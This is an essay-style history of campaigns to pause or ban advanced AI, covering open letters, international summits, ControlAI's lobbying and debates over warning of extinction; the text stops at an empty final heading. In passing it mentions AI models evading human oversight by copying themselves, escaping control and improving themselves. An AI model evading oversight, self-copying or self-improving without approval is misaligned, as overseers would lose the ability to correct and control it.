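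### The quiet years

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers had not intended, and that the makers might get only one chance to set its goals correctly. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent such a machine from being built. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide. He still thought the order of inventions mattered, and recommended delaying dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones.

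The Future of Life Institute, founded the same year, tried to interest the people who did build AI. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it held a private conference for them, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for. An open letter followed on 11 January 2015. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, says the first 70 or so signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and all three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had recently bought.

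The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) described the potential benefits of AI as "huge" and called for research on how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". More than 11,000 people eventually signed it. The wording made signing easy because it didn't require anyone to stop what they were doing.

In January 2017 the institute took a larger group to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who later rejected the warnings about catastrophe. None of the principles set a limit precise enough to tell whether a company had broken it.

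### Why so few people asked for a slowdown

One reason was fear of ridicule. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the institute's president, told Albergotti that people had kept their anxiety to themselves because they did not want to look like "Luddite scaremongers".

Some also feared starting a race. Anyone who warns that AI could dominate the world also tells governments and rich men that it would be worth having. Szilard's warnings in 1939 helped start the American bomb programme. Musk praised Bostrom's book in 2014, and in February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That December the two men helped found OpenAI, partly because Musk did not trust Google with the technology. The fear of a race was reasonable, since two of the people who took the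 danger most seriously had responded by creating another competitor.

Others worried about losing access to the AI companies. Safety researchers had friends there and hoped to influence the companies from inside. One researcher, Steven Byrnes, predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail and that AI developers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

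Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace (2022) argued that people had rejected slowing AI without much thought, and described a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. Her main complaint was that people who were willing to spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed persuading others not to build a bad one as too ambitious. She did not claim that slowing AI was certainly right.

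Grace disputed the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, arguing that societies do it all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have also held back nuclear power and human cloning. Most of her examples are weaker precedents than they seem, because a country that falls behind in cloning, for instance, does not have to fear the country that leads. Biological weapons are a closer match, but the Soviet Union violated the treaty banning them.

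Her answer to the argument about races was more original. Suppose two players each have ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit and has a probability d of destroying everything both of them own. If the world survives and only one player has built AI, that player takes the other's ten units.

- If the rival builds, a player who stays out loses 10 whatever happens, and a player who also builds loses 1 + 10d on average. Building is better if d is below 90%.
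- If the rival holds back, building alone is worth 9 − 20d and staying out is worth 0. Building is better only if d is below 45%.

Grace set d at 50%. At that level each player does best by copying the other, so two players who can talk have a good chance of both staying out of the race. In the earlier two-state example, a state whose rival was racing gained 2 by racing too, however large the danger was. But Grace's players lose the prize along with everything else in a disaster, so a large enough danger removes the reason to race.

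Half of the AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or less, and at that level both of her players would build. But she invented the stakes, and extinction is presumably far worse than losing to a rival. If each player lost 200 units in the event of destruction instead of ten, the 45% threshold would fall to about 4%, so even at a risk of 5%, a player would do best to hold back if its rival did. The 90% threshold would not change, because once one player builds, the danger is the same whether or not the other does. Grace reasonably concluded only that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

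She acknowledges that her account of the taboo is based on conversations in her own circle. She also says that others had recently begun to think the same, so the essay probably reflected a change of mood as much as it caused one.

### The pause letter

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, publicly called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about a week earlier. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. Other AI research could continue.

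Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed the letter at first, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Others have reported more than 50,000, and the difference may be due to signature checks, since pranksters had added false names.

The request was hard to define and to verify. There was no agreed measure of how powerful a model was. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) restated the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. Outsiders also had no right to inspect a laboratory. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so his company may have been doing part of what the letter asked without agreeing to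 it, but outsiders could not tell.

No company announced a pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that if anything the companies had sped up. Musk, the most famous signatory, had set up his own AI company, xAI, in the month the letter appeared.

Tegmark said in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make the subject respectable. Earlier evidence supports this explanation, although it was a convenient one after the letter had failed to bring about a pause. That spring, two MIT students wrote to 143 early signatories and got answers from 37, whom they quote in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read it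 all. Many wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Still, the answers suggest that journalists read too much into the signatures if they took them as a count of experts who favoured a pause or feared extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger since the early 2000s, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said states should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres. On 30 March a reporter asked President Biden's press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Yudkowsky's idea was outside the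 Overton window, if the test is whether colleagues and journalists dismiss an idea as too extreme.

### Hinton's resignation and OpenAI's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, did not sign the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google while he worked there. In May he resigned to speak freely. "These things are getting smarter than us," he warned, as quoted in AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023). His resignation got attention partly because he had no product to promote and was giving up a job to give this warning.

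The companies were also talking to governments. Altman met Biden that month and then told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He supported licences for makers of the most advanced models.

On 22 May Altman and two colleagues proposed an international scheme in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Governments could merge the leading projects into one, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year, which is now called pacing. An international authority, "something like an IAEA", would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or compute. Companies would first follow its likely rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then adopt them.

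The authority OpenAI proposed would have been more powerful than the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests. Like the agency, it would carry out audits, but it would also test AI systems against safety standards and restrict how far companies could deploy them. The agency has no such power over a country's reactors.

The three OpenAI executives rejected stopping superintelligence altogether. They argued that more developers could afford to build it every year, so a ban would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. The argument has some merit, since inspectors enforcing a permanent ban would have to watch ever smaller projects, while those enforcing a speed limit could raise the threshold over time. But a speed limit would also require finding every large project in the world, including secret ones, so it would not avoid the problem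 of surveillance.

The pause letter had quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that developers might at some point need outside review and limits on the growth of compute. The signatories had answered, "That point is now." OpenAI's proposal accepted the principle but did not say when such measures should begin. The company's executives thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies.

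### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". More than 350 people signed it at first. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. No leaders from Meta signed.

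The sentence was short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message, and that experts who disagreed about the details could all accept 22 words. If each of 30 proposals had the support of 90% of experts, as each Asilomar principle did, and their views on different proposals were unrelated, only about 4% would accept all 30. People do sign texts they partly disagree with, as happened with the pause letter, but their signatures are then weaker evidence of what they believe.

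Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that the most severe risks could be "difficult to voice". In *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), they said they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window". The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had also relied on famous names, but none of its signatories ran a company building the weapons it warned about.

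The statement was fairly strong evidence of agreement. Its signatories included two of the three scientists who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, and the three chief executives who would lose most from strict rules. It did not show what most researchers thought, because the organisers had started with people they expected to agree, and LeCun, the third Turing Award winner, did not sign. It also could not show agreement about what to do, since it proposed nothing.

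On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament in her 2023 State of the Union address, then urged members to finish the AI Act, the EU's law on AI (von der Leyen, 2023). On 26 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also quoted it, in a speech on AI, and argued that leaders had a duty to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of such risks (Sunak, 2023). He added that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over them yet, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

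This is good evidence that the sentence gave politicians cover. A prime minister could now talk about human extinction in a formal speech and attribute the concern to experts. Two months after the laughter, the White House press secretary also gave a serious answer to a reporter's question about the statement. The comparison is imperfect, because Yudkowsky had written about bombing data centres, while the statement contained no specific demands. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also changed what people thought AI could do, and would have done so without any open letter.

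The statement gave as much political cover to leaders who wanted a law as to those who did not. Von der Leyen's Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the statement at most helped her finish a law she already wanted. Neither she nor Sunak proposed a pause.

It was also a rough test of Grace's guess that convincing the ten most important laboratory leaders of the danger would slow AI down considerably. Three of the most important now said publicly that they were convinced, but their companies kept developing AI. Either they did not mean it, or their fear of losing to the others was stronger, as we would expect from the two-state example.

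### Distraction, marketing and rules that suit the leaders

Many critics thought the warnings did harm by drawing attention away from what AI was already doing. The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, as evidence that AI poses serious risks. Within days, all four publicly objected that the real dangers were companies' exploitation of workers and other people's data, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few firms. They wrote that talk of uncontrollable digital minds helped the firms avoid blame. In October, Computer Weekly reported similar complaints from a panel at the Royal Society and noted that Britain's new £100 million AI taskforce focused on threats to public safety and global security.

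The campaigners replied that they cared about both catastrophic risks and present harms. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and the Center for AI Safety said it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. This only partly answers the objection, because politicians have limited time. Researchers have since run experiments on whether such warnings crowd out concern about present harms. The evidence from politicians in 2023 was mixed. Von der Leyen cited extinction in support of a law that mainly covers present uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. The critics have a better case with Sunak, who put money and diplomacy into frontier risks while declining to legislate.

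Others regarded the warnings as marketing. A company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. The philosopher Émile Torres complained, in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that some of the letter's supporters had spent years promoting the technology they now feared. OpenAI's history partly supports this complaint. Marketing is a weaker explanation of why people gave the warnings, because Hinton and Bengio had nothing to sell and Altman had written about the threat before OpenAI existed. But a sincere warning can still serve as advertising, and the companies had little reason to object to that.

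The third complaint was that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller ones. OpenAI's proposal exempted companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold", so at first the burden would have fallen mainly on OpenAI and a few rivals. But the threshold could still protect them, because a newcomer would need a licence just as it began to compete, from a regulator whose experience came from overseeing the established firms. OpenAI had also publicly called for regulation, yet *Time* reported in June 2023 that it had lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act. Aguirre accused the big technology companies of admitting the danger while aggressively fighting regulation.

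These complaints are reasons to look closely at who drafts the rules, but they have no bearing on how large the risk is. The complaint about incumbents applies most strongly to OpenAI's scheme, because it was the only one of the 2023 texts in which a leading company described the regulator it wanted.

### The Bletchley summit

Sunak invited governments and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His most disputed invitation was to China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and could not be trusted with the subject. That autumn the press had also reported allegations of Chinese spying in Parliament. Sunak answered that a serious strategy required at least trying to engage every leading AI power. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology.

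The European Union and 28 countries endorsed the declaration: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia did not endorse it. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

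The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems of control. Getting Washington and Beijing to accept that sentence was an achievement. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) goes further and calls the declaration "a landmark agreement". The campaigners had reached this point less than eight months after the pause letter. But the declaration does not include the word "extinction", and it gives as much space to bias, privacy and the benefits of AI as to catastrophic harm.

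The declaration did not bind anyone to do anything. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "affirm" that AI should be safe, "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. They promise to act "as appropriate" and recognise that their approaches may differ. The text sets no capability limit and provides for no inspectors or penalties, so a government could have endorsed it and kept racing to develop AI without violating it. The Biological Weapons Convention also lacks inspectors, but it contains a prohibition that a state can break.

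Biden had done more on his own two days earlier, when he signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Most of the summit's practical results were also separate from the declaration. The British government launched an AI Safety Institute to test new models and told Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report, which grew into the annual *International AI Safety Report*.

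On the second day a smaller group discussed testing new models for dangerous capabilities. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which agreed to cooperate voluntarily on testing. China had signed the declaration but was not in this group. Sunak could therefore satisfy both sides of the argument over inviting China, but the testing agreement lacked the state whose restraint the others would most need. The declaration's only date for further work was 2024, when the governments said they looked forward to meeting again.

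## 2024 to early 2026: summits drop the subject and campaigners change method

Governments met again in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and for a while their promises became more specific. On the first day, 16 AI companies agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models and to say when a severe risk would become "intolerable". They also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI among the signatories, and one Chinese company, Zhipu.

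No company had made even a conditional promise of this kind in response to the pause letter. But each company would choose its own threshold and judge for itself whether a model had crossed it. Bengio welcomed the commitments and said governments would obviously have to add regulation.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. Their examples were a model that helps terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight, perhaps by copying itself. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

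The companies did better than the governments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that 12 companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them were among the 16 that had signed in Seoul. All 16 had promised to publish before the French summit in February 2025, but the other six, including Zhipu, Samsung and the French company Mistral, still had not.

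### Paris and New Delhi

Trump's return to office only partly explains why safety slipped down the agenda. British officials were already calling the French meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, six months before he won the election. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign that year, led by IBM and Meta, to convince Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Some lawmakers who had sounded alarmed in 2023 toned down their language. Familiarity may also have played a part. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), people began using AI for schoolwork and birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world.

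Vice President JD Vance made the change explicit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He added, however, that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025, *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

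Sixty-one countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance had complained about excessive regulation, while a spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told reporters that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security, DW reported. Campaigners largely agreed with the British complaint. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign so vague a text, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

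The Paris statement did not include the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States signed the declaration, as did China, Russia, Iran and more than 80 other countries. MeriTalk describes the declaration as non-binding and quotes its support for "industry-led voluntary measures". This was close to the American position, so the United States had little reason to refuse. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation and called for countries to reject global governance of AI outright. He argued that AI would not improve people's lives under "bureaucracies and centralized control". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact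 Summit* (2026) announced new financing to help other countries buy American AI.

The number of countries endorsing the summit declarations rose from 28 at Bletchley to more than 80 in New Delhi, while the texts contained less and less about catastrophe. A long list of signatories is therefore a poor measure of support for limits on AI.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China reached their one understanding on AI in this period outside the summits. Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI but announced no result.

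The nuclear statement required little sacrifice from either country. Neither wanted a machine to decide when to launch its missiles, and the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022. Nobody can check compliance, because inspectors would need access to command systems that each country keeps extremely secret. The statement also left open how far AI may shape the warnings and options that a leader sees before deciding. Like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, it is evidence that a state will give up something it does not want, but it is little help in predicting whether either country would give up an advantage.

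Scientists from China and the West went further, although they could not commit their governments. In October 2023 Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in England. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. A fourth meeting followed in Shanghai in July 2025.

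The IDAIS organisers' model is Pugwash. If scientists who advise rival governments can agree on a text in private, officials will have a proposal ready when they want one, and some reason to think the other side might accept it. Pugwash was most useful once governments were negotiating, as in 1962, when its participants suggested sealed seismic stations. In 2024 and 2025 governments were not negotiating limits on AI, so there were no talks for the IDAIS proposals to inform.

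### ControlAI goes to the lawmakers

As governments lost interest, some campaigners stopped relying on experts' open letters. ControlAI, a non-profit, started with short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes. When it had money for a longer campaign on superintelligence, it first used what Gabriel Alfour, who devised its later strategy, calls traditional methods, but found it hard to tell how much difference they made. Its staff now email every lawmaker instead, meet those who answer, tell them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to do something about it in public (Alfour 2026, *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*).

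Alfour thinks most organisations worry too much about persuasion, which he calls "literally the easiest step" because lawmakers already want to stay alive. He says the difficult parts are getting their attention, informing them and finding something each of them can do. ControlAI (2026) expects informed governments to ban superintelligence at home and then form a coalition that could use inspections and sanctions to enforce a ban abroad.

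ControlAI began writing to British lawmakers in December 2024, with about three people working on the campaign and no contacts. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures had signed its statement. About 48.5% of the lawmakers it briefed who did not already support the campaign went on to sign. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), which compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. Its two authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

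The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the meetings led to parliamentary hearings. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators now back a call for an international ban on superintelligent AI, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. By the summer of 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers across Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States (ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*).

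Meetings seem to have achieved far more than letters from the public. ControlAI's supporters sent British lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which led to perhaps five to ten signatures.

lgonza judges the campaign to be among the fastest in recent British politics. It gained about 94 supporters a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a small group campaigning for a climate and nature law. But ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Only about 46 of its signatories were MPs, which works out at 35 a year, and Zero Hour's 192 MPs over five and a half years come to the same rate. ControlAI did have the harder subject, since Parliament had already declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour started.

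It is less certain what the signatures mean. When Alfour announced the first 112, one reader counted only 35 of the 650 MPs among them. He looked up what five of those MPs had said about AI and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. The statement was also easy to sign. It attributes the warning about extinction to scientists and chief executives, adds that superintelligence would compromise security, and asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI, without mentioning a ban.

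Some supporters have competing goals. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the British campaign, wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. She also told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. A government could make that investment and ban superintelligence, but it could also invest and ignore the ban.

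In September 2026 the campaign finally asked British politicians for a prohibition. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to ban the development and use of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backbench bills rarely become law without government support. Still, the letter is better evidence than the earlier statement, because its signatories publicly supported a specific and drastic law.

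### A book, protests and two appeals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, had spent most of its existence on technical research into making superintelligence safe. In January 2024 its leaders announced that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that they would prioritize public communication and policy. They reasoned that no government would agree to a worldwide halt until many more people understood why MIRI wanted one.

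Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book reached the *New York Times* best-seller list, and MIRI followed it with a draft treaty. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written a few months before the book came out, Soares reports that he and Yudkowsky had asked seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time.

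This is a small sample, and Soares acknowledges that the rest of his evidence is selective. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Praise for a book is also weaker than support for its conclusion. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes among its endorsements one from Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, who wrote that they "raise an incredibly serious issue", which someone who opposed a ban could also have written.

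PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers who hope to turn widespread unease about AI into pressure on politicians for a treaty to pause development. Its protests have been small. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing a model before publishing a safety report on it. That August, 60 British lawmakers made the same accusation in an open letter. Google denied it, but the voluntary promises had at least given campaigners a standard to hold a company to. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, describes a later protest as good for the group's solidarity but not for attracting attention.

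The demand itself may partly explain the low turnout. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that few people will rally behind a request that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does. In the two-state example, asking for a conditional promise makes sense because stopping alone achieves little, but it makes a bad slogan. The Nuclear Freeze also asked both sides to stop together, but its name was short and voters could picture what would stop.

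Two public appeals came out in the autumn of 2025. Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN on 22 September, backed by more than 200 prominent people. The signatories asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers hoped that rivals who could not agree on how fast to develop AI might still agree on what it must never do. The call left the choice of red lines to governments. This made it easier to sign, but diplomats would have had to do most of the difficult work. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

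A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The supporters came from across American politics. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, names Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Steve Bannon, who advised Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former head of the US armed forces. More than 136,000 people had signed by 2026, according to *Cheat sheet*, a handout for volunteer lobbyists. Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had signed the 2023 statement that AI might cause extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed in 2023, but they did not sign this call for a ban on what they were building.

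### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

Many policy organisations whose staff privately fear extinction do not mention it to officials. They ask for modest measures, such as better testing, in the language officials already use. They reason that politicians see many lobbyists and stop listening to anyone who sounds extreme, as talk of extinction still does. An adviser who keeps access can win small measures now and propose bigger ones after an accident. The title of one 2026 essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, summarises this advice.

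Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that helped organise the red lines call. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he describes how about ten organisations, most of which had signed the call, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming a single risk. They meant it as a "door-opener" and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would reject the whole document. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then refused to sign and sent its own text. Segerie still calls the others' choice a "defensible bet".

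Alfour answers that the fear of exclusion has proved wrong. Experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding regulation, but over 100 of them put their names to both. This is strong evidence that backbenchers and peers do not shut out blunt campaigners. Moderate organisations, however, mostly want access to ministers and civil servants, and ControlAI has not yet shown that plain speech works on them. By lgonza's count, British ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Companies have far more people to send, so bluntness may not explain the difference.

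The strongest claim for candour is that most decision-makers have never heard the argument. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums did not know that serious people think there is a big problem. He also searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "superintelligence" in 15. Keyword searches miss a lot, and a reader who searched by meaning found 108 submissions that raised loss of control, though Segerie replied that only about nine discussed anything like extinction. By his count, 40 members of Congress, or 7%, had spoken publicly about loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026. He runs an organisation that briefs policymakers on these risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the figures are all consistent with it.

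Some leaders have heard the argument and remain unmoved. Sunak and von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023 and proposed no pause. Soares himself cites Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes control. When an interviewer asked whether America could pause if that began to happen, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Plain speech may have raised his estimate of the danger, R in the two-state example, but it did not raise p, his confidence that China would stop. Plain speech could even encourage a race, if politicians conclude that they must be the first to have something so powerful.

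The advocates of candour also disagree about persuasion. Alfour considers it easy, while Segerie thinks a single meeting achieves almost nothing. Segerie cites canvassing research in which a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and he wants officials to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Canvassers usually raise subjects on which voters already have opinions, so lawmakers who have none about superintelligence may be easier to persuade, but their views may also be easier to reverse. One of Alfour's critics argued that information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that a law that costs companies a lot of money needs supporters who really believe in it.

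Soares goes further, arguing that modest requests can do harm. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about the risk of extinction and to demand stronger rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares noticed that critics such as Vance discussed it as an ordinary attempt to protect big companies from competition. He argued that it would look "fishy" to a politician if people who believed everyone might die asked only for annual reports.

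Habryka, another of Alfour's critics, had a similar suspicion about ControlAI's old deepfake campaign. He guessed that the group had exaggerated the harm from deepfakes because it wanted to slow AI for other reasons. Alfour denied this.

Soares admits that he and his friend could each explain the veto, so it did not settle their argument. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill from the same state senator that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This favours the friend, since a milder request succeeded where a stronger one had failed, at least in California. But the law does not come close to limiting what companies may build, and nobody knows whether small laws like it will lead to larger ones or let politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem.

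Candour could also damage campaigners' reputations years later. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Even if a campaigner correctly put the chance of this at 40%, there would be a 60% chance that 2030 arrived without superintelligence, and many lawmakers would then remember only a false alarm. An organisation that had instead asked for incident reports would keep its reputation. Campaigners can reduce this risk by tying their warnings to what AI systems can do instead of to a date, although lawmakers can easily put off acting on a threat that has no date.

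Moderates could lose credibility too. An official who learns that an adviser on testing standards has feared human extinction all along may wonder what else the adviser left out. Preserving a good reputation for 2031 will also be of little use if superintelligence arrives before then.

On the evidence so far, campaigners can warn legislators about the risk of extinction without being shut out, and those who avoid the subject for fear of ridicule are probably too cautious. The case for asking for a ban immediately is weaker, because ControlAI collected most of its British signatures by combining a frightening description of the danger with a fairly ordinary request for regulation. Both sides tend to understate how close this is to the moderates' method.

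## April to December 2026: incidents and appeals from inside the AI companies

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Less than a year later, all three publicly supported slowing down frontier AI, although none accepted a ban. Their main reason for supporting a slowdown was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next, stronger AI.

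### Mythos and the June proposals

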